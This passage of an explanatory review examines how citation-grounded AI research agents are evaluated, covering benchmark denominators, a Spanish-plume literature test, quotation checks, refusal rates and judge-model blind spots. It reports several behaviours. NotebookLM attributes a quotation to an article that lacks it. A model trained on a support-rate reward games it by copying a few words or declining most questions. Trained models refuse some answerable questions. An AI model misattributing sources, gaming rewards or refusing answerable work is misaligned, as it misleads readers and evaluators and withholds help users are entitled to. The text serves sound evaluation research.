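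Nearly all the gain in citations came from imitation. The second stage added less than two points, which could be chance. Zheng and colleagues also removed the reward for using evidence, but reported only the effect on the answers, which was small. The comparison with other companies' models is less certain because the judge was Qwen3-30B-A3B. They built SciLENS from the same model, so the judge may share SciLENS's mistakes.

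### Why these scores don't belong in one ranking

Four research teams have now measured PaperQA2 or a related agent, with very different results.

| Measured by | What the score covers | Judge | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | Cited DOIs that exist (Edison's agent) | Registry lookup | 99.1 |
| Skarlinski and colleagues | Cited statements that their sources support | Experts | 86.1 |
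| Asai and colleagues | Precision and recall for statements that need a citation | Automatic | 48.0 |
| Singh and colleagues | Precision and recall with every sentence as a claim | GPT-4o | 25.3 |

The first score doesn't measure support. The second leaves out statements with no citation, while the last counts even sentences that don't need a citation. In the experts' grades for the gene articles, PaperQA2 leads Wikipedia by 15 points if only cited statements count. The lead grows to more than 21 points if uncited statements count too, because Wikipedia has more of them.

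Changing the denominator can also reverse a ranking. Suppose two reports have 20 sentences each. The first has five cited sentences, all supported, and the second has 16, of which 12 are supported. The first report scores higher as a share of cited sentences (100% to 75%), but the second scores higher as a share of all sentences (60% to 25%).

The results differed in a similar way on the 100 computer science questions. PaperQA2 scored 8.5 points higher than OpenScholar with GPT-4o in the tests by Asai and colleagues, but the two scored almost the same in those by Singh and colleagues. The denominator is only one possible reason, since the teams also used different judging procedures and gave PaperQA2 papers from different searches. Asai and colleagues warn that scoring one sentence at a time may be too strict, because a sentence without a citation often relies on one in a neighboring sentence.

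Scores can also depend on the version of the model used as the judge. When Singh and colleagues switched the judge from one 2024 release of GPT-4o to a later one, Scholar QA's score for required content rose from 58.0 to 67.3, although its reports had not changed. The ranking of the systems stayed about the same.

Judges may also see different amounts of the source. In their survey of evaluation methods, Zhang and colleagues give the example of SurGE, a test for AI-written literature surveys. SurGE judges citations from titles and abstracts, so a claim based on a table in the body of a paper could fail even if the paper fully supports it. They add that experts' agreement with SurGE's scores for structure and content doesn't validate its citation scores, which the experts did not assess.

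Even within one study, comparing two complete systems can't show which step caused the difference between them. The ablation of OpenScholar's reranker therefore supports the value of selecting evidence better than any of the rankings do.

### Reading 102 articles about the Spanish plume

The Spanish plume is a weather pattern associated with severe storms in western Europe. A 2025 review by David Schultz and others found 102 articles that used the term and classified them by how they used it. Four were specifically about the plume and 14 used it as an integral part of their argument, making 18 substantial articles. The other 84 mentioned it only in passing.

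This gave Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, a set of articles whose contents they already knew. They first had five AI tools search for the 102 articles. Together, the tools named only 57, mainly because they lacked access. Once the researchers logged in to a university library, OpenAI's coding agent Codex found 82, up from 42, and Claude Code found 79, up from 15.

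The next test removed the problem of access by giving Codex, Claude Code and NotebookLM all 102 articles. Each built a database with one row per article and 17 columns, including the role of the term in the article and a supporting quotation with its page number. A program then searched the articles for every quotation, ignoring formatting differences.

| Result | Codex | Claude Code | NotebookLM |
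|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial articles recognized (of 18) | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Passing mentions classed as substantial (of 84) | 66 (79%) | 34 (40%) | 65 (77%) |
| Quotations given | 100 | 101 | 101 |
| Word for word | 100 | 101 | 94 |
| Wording altered | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Word for word and on the stated page | 100 | 98 | 42 |

Of the 302 quotations, 295 were exact. The other seven came from the right articles, but NotebookLM had dropped or changed words without marking the change. It also mixed up PDF page numbers with those printed in the journals, and many of its page numbers matched neither. Codex gave no quotation for two articles, which it marked as not mentioning the plume in the main text. In one of them, the term appeared only in the reference list.

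The tools were much worse at judging how the articles used the term. Of the articles Codex labeled substantial, 21% were, compared with 22% for NotebookLM and 35% for Claude Code. Finding all 18 substantial articles is weak evidence of accuracy, because a tool that labeled every article substantial would also find them, and 18% of its labels would be correct.

The benchmark is one research team's judgment, and some articles may be borderline, but such cases are unlikely to account for 66 of 84 errors. The form may have contributed, because every article needed an entry in all 17 columns, including details such as storm hazards and the properties of the air, and looking for those details could make a brief mention seem more substantial. Al Kalbani and colleagues tested only one prompt, one topic and one run of each tool, so neither the cause nor the differences between the tools are certain.

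### Quotations in the finished reviews

The same three tools then synthesized the 102 articles under ten themes. The prompt required a source and page for each claim and forbade web searches and outside knowledge. Schultz checked every direct quotation in the Codex and NotebookLM syntheses, but only those in the first two themes of Claude Code's.

Codex used no direct quotations, and every quotation that Schultz checked in Claude Code's synthesis was accurate. NotebookLM used two quotations, both faulty. One had the wrong page number. The other was attributed to a 2024 article on windstorms in France, with a page number that the article doesn't have. The quoted sentence isn't in the article, but it appears word for word in a referee's comment on the manuscript. If the comment was not among the supplied files, NotebookLM may have reproduced it from its training data, but Al Kalbani and colleagues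 don't establish where it came from. The quotation would have failed a check against the named article.

Schultz and Alexandra Anderson-Frey, an expert on severe storms who had not worked on the original review, rated the syntheses without knowing which tool had written each one. The table gives their average ratings out of 5.

| Tool | Accuracy (Schultz) | Insight (Schultz) | Accuracy (Anderson-Frey) | Insight (Anderson-Frey) |
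|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 3.7 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| Claude Code | 4.3 | 4.2 | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| NotebookLM | 4.2 | 3.4 | 3.7 | 2.3 |

Schultz preferred Claude Code's synthesis and Anderson-Frey slightly preferred Codex's, but both found the texts largely accurate and short on insight. Anderson-Frey called the outputs "fine, but quite uninsightful". The lack of insight may be partly due to the prompt, which had many rules against unsupported statements and nothing to encourage interpretation.

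The reviewers also found mistakes that a check of the quotations would miss. One synthesis said that a warm current of air brought cooler air. Another claimed "absolute consensus" in the literature, although the prompt had forbidden claims of consensus that the sources did not demonstrate. A third error, describing the plume as warm and moist, came from several of the articles themselves. In the 1968 paper that first described the mechanism, the air is warm and dry and lies above a moist layer. A judge model that compared the synthesis's sentence with one of those later articles would correctly find it supported.

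### When the quotation is right and the source is misjudged

An agent can mistake a passing mention for a substantial discussion. This differs from overstating a finding, because the claim can match the quoted words perfectly. Suppose a paper on hospital lighting remarks in its introduction that "earlier research has linked night work to high blood pressure". An agent could quote this exactly, give the right page and list the paper as evidence of a link. If it found nine such papers and added the study of nurses, it might report that ten studies link night work to high blood pressure. All ten quotations would pass a verbatim match, and a judge model that saw only the quotations might approve the claim, even if the other nine papers were all referring to the study of nurses.

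The evidence-first systems have no obvious protection against this. OpenScholar, PaperQA2 and Scholar QA all select passages for their relevance to the question, and a passing mention can be highly relevant. OpenScholar's ranking also favors highly cited papers, and PaperQA2's summaries include the journal and citation count, but these describe the paper as a whole and don't show whether the passage reports the paper's own result or repeats someone else's.

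Agents that misclassified more articles in the database did not necessarily misuse more of them in the synthesis. Codex misclassified the most passing mentions but cited only 14 of the 84 in its synthesis. Claude Code misclassified the fewest but cited 61. It also cited all 18 substantial articles, but it cited more than three-quarters of the collection overall, so readers could infer little from a citation about whether the article had studied the plume.

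A better check would determine where in the paper a passage comes from and whether the paper presents its own evidence for the claim. The agent could record this beside each quotation. People would need to check those labels against the papers, because all three tools had a column for the role of the term and often filled it in wrongly.

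## What do these methods cost in fluency, coverage and effort?

A report made up only of quotations that code had checked would contain no invented findings, but it might be tiresome to read and never fully answer the question. Staying close to the sources may also lead to stilted prose, omitted content, refusals to answer, and extra computation. Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024) measured several of these effects with human readers in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*.

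### From pure quotation to free writing

Worledge and colleagues defined five "operating points", ways of answering a question that differ in how far the text may depart from its sources. One of their questions was whether the directors of the films *La Vuelta de Martín Fierro* and *Joy Division* came from the same country.

| Operating point | What the system may write | Answer about the films |
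|---|---|---|
| Extractive | A list of passages from the sources | Passages about the films and their directors |
| Quoted | Exact quotations, with few other words | Four quotations that identify the directors and their nationalities |
| Paraphrased | The same information in new words | The same facts, reworded |
| Entailed | Anything that follows from the quotations | No, one director was Argentine and the other British |
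| Abstractive | Uncited information as well | The same conclusion, perhaps with facts from memory |

GPT-4 wrote the quoted answers from passages the researchers supplied. It then rewrote each one in the paraphrased, entailed and abstractive styles without seeing the passages again. For comparison, the researchers had GPT-4 answer from memory and added citations afterwards, and they collected answers from Google's Gemini in August and September 2024.

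The 480 questions included web searches, requests to explain something to a third-grader, health questions, and questions that required facts from several sources. Annotators rated each answer's fluency and usefulness on three-point scales. They were also timed as they judged whether the citations supported everything in each sentence. The support rates below come from the published counts.

| Answer | Average words | Citations per cited sentence | Fully supported sentences |
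|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted | 57 | 1.19 | 90% |
| Paraphrased | 60 | 1.33 | 89% |
| Entailed | 33 | 1.90 | 85% |
| Abstractive | 38 | 1.75 | 76% |
| GPT-4 from memory | 34 | 3.14 | 43% |
| Gemini | 48 | 1.00 | 17% |

Fluency and usefulness were both higher for GPT-4's answers from memory than for the lists of passages. Worledge and colleagues report that usefulness was more than 200% higher, but an average on a scale from 1 to 3 can't rise that much, so they presumably rescaled the ratings. The ratings measure how useful an answer seemed, not whether it was correct. The top rating also required a concise answer, which counted heavily against the lists of passages because they averaged 236 words.

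The entailed answers, which GPT-4 wrote from the quotations alone, matter most for extract-then-write generation. They were much more useful than the quoted answers, and their support rate was only about five percentage points lower. Choosing the evidence first therefore doesn't force a system to write stilted prose. Most of the loss in readability came from presenting the quotations themselves as the answer.

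GPT-4 and the 2024 version of Gemini are now very old. Newer human evaluations cover parts of this trade-off, but they don't repeat the comparison across all five operating points.

### Stilted prose

When a quoted answer received less than the top rating for fluency, its paraphrased version received the top rating 91% of the time. Usually, the quotation didn't fit the sentence around it. For example, one answer said that a film series would have no next movie "as 'Ascendent, but the film never saw the light of day'".

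About a quarter of the quoted answers the researchers examined fell short of the top rating for usefulness, and just over half of those were too long. Among the low-rated answers for third-graders, 72% had an unsuitable style, with words such as "bicameral" and "synodical". A newer model could probably join quotations more smoothly, but it couldn't simplify the quoted words.

### Omitted content, and why synthesis suffers most

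Some quoted answers gave all the premises but left out the conclusion, as the one about the two directors did. This fault appeared in 52.5% of the low-rated quoted answers to questions that combined several sources, compared with 8% to 10% for the other kinds of question.

A quotation can also leave out information that the source contains. When asked who played Jack's mother in the comedy *30 Rock*, GPT-4 quoted a sentence about the role that referred to the actress only as "she", although her name, Elaine Stritch, appeared elsewhere in the passages.

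Selecting evidence first can make answers less accurate, even when the model is free to draw conclusions from that evidence. *VeriCite* includes a baseline in which Llama 3 8B wrote its answers from summaries instead of full passages. On ambiguous factual questions, its correctness score fell only from 38.4 to 37.8. On MuSiQue, whose questions require several linked facts, it fell from 12.2 to 3.2. This is probably because a summary can leave out a detail that seems unimportant until it is read alongside a related passage. Exact quotations would avoid paraphrasing errors, but they could omit the same details.

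Synthesis suffers most because its conclusions often aren't written down anywhere. Suppose an agent has found these three invented results:

> [1] Among 4,200 nurses we followed for six years, those on regular night shifts were 18% more likely to report high blood pressure than those on day shifts.
>
> [2] In cuff measurements, blood pressure did not differ between bus drivers on day and night routes.
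>
> [3] In our questionnaire, 22% of factory workers on nights reported high blood pressure, compared with 18% of those on days.

With quotation alone, the agent can list the three results. It can't point out that they disagree, because none of the papers mentions the others. A supported inference adds the comparison:

Both studies that relied on workers' own reports found more high blood pressure among night workers, while the study that measured blood pressure found no difference [1][2][3].

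This sentence is probably the most useful one in the report, and a reader can confirm it from the three quotations. But a system that requires a matching sentence for every claim would reject it. A judge model that compared it with one source at a time would also reject it, because each source supports only part of it. The agent still could not conclude that night workers exaggerate their blood pressure, since the studies differ in occupation as well as method.

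Background knowledge causes a similar problem. Readers would benefit from knowing that people can have high blood pressure without being aware of it, but the three papers may not explain this. An agent could search for a source that does or, like Scholar QA, label the sentence as coming from memory.

In the clinical study of compulsory quotation, Claude Opus 5 made no fewer claims when asked for more complete quotations, but the questions rarely required a comparison that wasn't already stated in a sentence of the source text.

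### Refusals

A system that must work from retrieved evidence has to decline when it finds none. Worledge and colleagues tested 300 questions for which they had to search for sources. Their quotation-based system declined 44, while GPT-4 answering from memory declined four. Twelve of the 44 refusals were unnecessary because the retrieved sources addressed the question. The other 32 came from failed searches.

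The pattern reversed on questions that came with good sources. The quotation-based system declined none of 300, while GPT-4 without the sources declined 28. Better retrieval would therefore prevent most of the quotation-based system's refusals.

Training a model to examine its evidence can also make it decline to answer too often. *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) describes models trained to assess each of several possibly conflicting documents before answering. The trained models declined 90% to 100% of the questions that lacked enough evidence, compared with 0% to 63% for untrained models. They also declined 1% to 12% of the answerable questions, mostly those with less support in the documents. That trade-off would be worthwhile for many purposes, but a literature review may be most valuable on the questions with little evidence.

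### Computation, and the time it saves readers

In the clinical study, Claude Opus 5 quoted more than 40 words for each claim. The claims themselves were probably about that long, so requiring quotations roughly doubled what the model had to write. GPT-4 had to write far more in the 2024 study, because it produced ten versions of each quoted answer and the researchers kept the one with the fewest unquoted words. They acknowledge that their system was too slow and expensive for ordinary use.

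*Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Signé, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurement of delay. Three small open models were told to put quotations in square brackets. In one version the models wrote the quotations freely, and in the other an opening bracket switched on constrained decoding until the model closed the bracket.

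| Model | Exact quotations, free | Exact quotations, constrained | Time per answer, free | Time per answer, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.0% | 100% | 1.3 seconds | 2.8 seconds |
| Mistral Nemo | 63.9% | 98.5% | 1.6 seconds | 3.1 seconds |
| Qwen3 4B | 87.1% | 100% | 1.3 seconds | 2.9 seconds |

The remaining errors seem to have occurred when a model wrote the bracket and the next letter as one token, which did not trigger the constraint. The ability to decline unanswerable questions hardly changed.

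The average delay about doubled, but the increase depended heavily on the amount of source text. On questions about aeronautics and space, constrained decoding added 0.2 to 0.3 seconds when the model had one short passage. With four irrelevant passages added, the time rose more than fivefold, from under 0.9 seconds to over 4.2. A research agent's context may contain far more text than that. Signé and colleagues attribute the delay to the steps that extract quotations, and report that it grows with the number of quotations. They did not optimize their system for speed, so a better implementation might reduce the delay.

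Quotations have these drawbacks, but they save readers time when checking answers. In the 2024 study, rewording a quoted answer increased the time to check a sentence by more than 40%, and sentences in GPT-4's answers from memory took about three times as long. Attribute First, which cites short spans, also roughly halved checking time for summaries. Quotations save less time over a whole answer, because quoted answers contain more words.

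A newer user study supports showing readers the source text. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had people check facts that an AI system had extracted from science articles. About 30% of these were wrong. People given the three most relevant paragraphs worked faster than those given the whole article and judged the facts about as accurately. Explanations written by a language model were also quick to use, but they made people less likely to notice errors.

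Readers can check an answer faster and still miss its errors. In *HoT* (2025), highlighting the facts that a model had used cut the average checking time from 62 to 47 seconds, but people who saw the highlights recognized wrong answers only 55% of the time. Many readers don't check at all. In the user study from *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), people clicked on about 12% of ChatGPT's references, the highest rate of any system tested, and were still mostly satisfied. Quotations save such readers no time, and only a check before publication would help them.

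### When a higher support rate means a worse answer

Most studies of these methods report the percentage of claims with support, which can rise simply because a system makes fewer claims. Take an invented report and two revisions of it:

| Report | Claims | Supported claims | Support rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 | 16 | 80% |
| Revision that removes the four unsupported claims | 16 | 16 | 100% |
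| Revision that keeps only the five easiest claims | 5 | 5 | 100% |

Both revisions have the same support rate, although one has lost 11 good claims. Reporting the number of supported claims per answer beside the rate shows the difference.

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) produced this problem in a real model in *Copying Is Not Grounding*. They used reinforcement learning to reward Qwen3.5-9B for the share of its sentences that the retrieved passages supported. They also tried two common safeguards, one that discouraged the model from drifting too far from its original behavior and one that penalized copying. The table shows the results on ambiguous factual questions.

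| Training | Supported sentences | Words per answer | Questions declined | Correctness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 74 | 6.1% | 45.5 |
| Reward for support | 98.9% | 14 | 0.0% | 27.6 |
| With a penalty for drifting | 92.3% | 60 | 14.7% | 41.8 |
| With a penalty for copying | 92.0% | 37 | 64.5% | 20.2 |

The model had learned to copy a few words and stop, since copied sentences are nearly always supported. When the researchers penalized copying, it declined to answer most questions or wrote sentences too vague to be wrong, like "The song was released" for a question about a song. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the same tendency toward brief, uninformative answers.

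Pham and colleagues then gave credit only for supported sentences that the model had written itself and that added something to the question. Across four models and five question sets, this raised the average support rate from 83.5% to 90.6%. Rewarding support while penalizing drift achieved a higher rate, 92.7%, but the new method was still better, because its answers covered more of the reference answers (46.8% against 42.0%) and blinded human annotators preferred them 28 times to 14. However, the new method made models less willing to decline when the passages contained no answer.

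A system can raise its count of supported claims by adding true statements that nobody asked for. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), about two-fifths of the long answers contained such filler, whichever training method produced them. One model in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) made 88% more factual claims than the original model, with precision 22 points higher, yet won only 45.7% of comparisons with it. The count should therefore include only claims that help to answer the question.

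### Would the quality scores notice what is missing?

Several experiments suggest that these methods do little harm to quality. In the study of constrained decoding, forcing quotations to be exact changed average overlap with reference answers by about one point out of 100, up for one model and down for the other two. AI-Q's report quality score also stayed the same when excerpts replaced its notes.

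Constrained decoding made quotations exact with little loss of fluency, but both versions in the comparison contained bracketed quotations, so it doesn't show how quoting itself affects fluency. Overlap scores can also miss awkward prose. Signé and colleagues note that these scores reward plausible paraphrases, and they recommend human evaluation as well.

Judge models have a different weakness. They rarely notice omissions. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) gave judges the transcript of a medical consultation and two versions of the doctor's note, one with a single error. The eight judge designs scored the flawed note lower 79% to 94% of the time when the error was added or altered information, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it was a missing fact, where chance is 50%.

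A judge model can also miss changes to the facts in a research report. *Super Research* (2026) tested this by removing one to three key facts from reports, or adding some, and having a judge model score them again. The score moved in the right direction in only 15% to 22% of cases, perhaps partly because the judge used a scale from 1 to 10, which leaves little room for small changes. A measure based on a map of the facts each report should contain moved in the right direction in 57% to 80% of cases.

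An unchanged score from a judge model is therefore weak evidence that a quote-first system has left nothing out. Human annotators' preferences and coverage of reference answers are better evidence. Pham and colleagues measured both, but on questions much simpler than a literature review.

Judges do better when they work from a list. Fox and colleagues had a model list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. A version that did this in one call flagged 37% of the notes with omissions and 6% of the complete ones. A version with separate steps raised fewer false alarms but found only 25% of the omissions and cost up to ten times as much. For a literature review, the list would also need the comparisons and disagreements that no single paper states. A system that lists facts one source at a time would miss these, so someone would have to work them out before the test.
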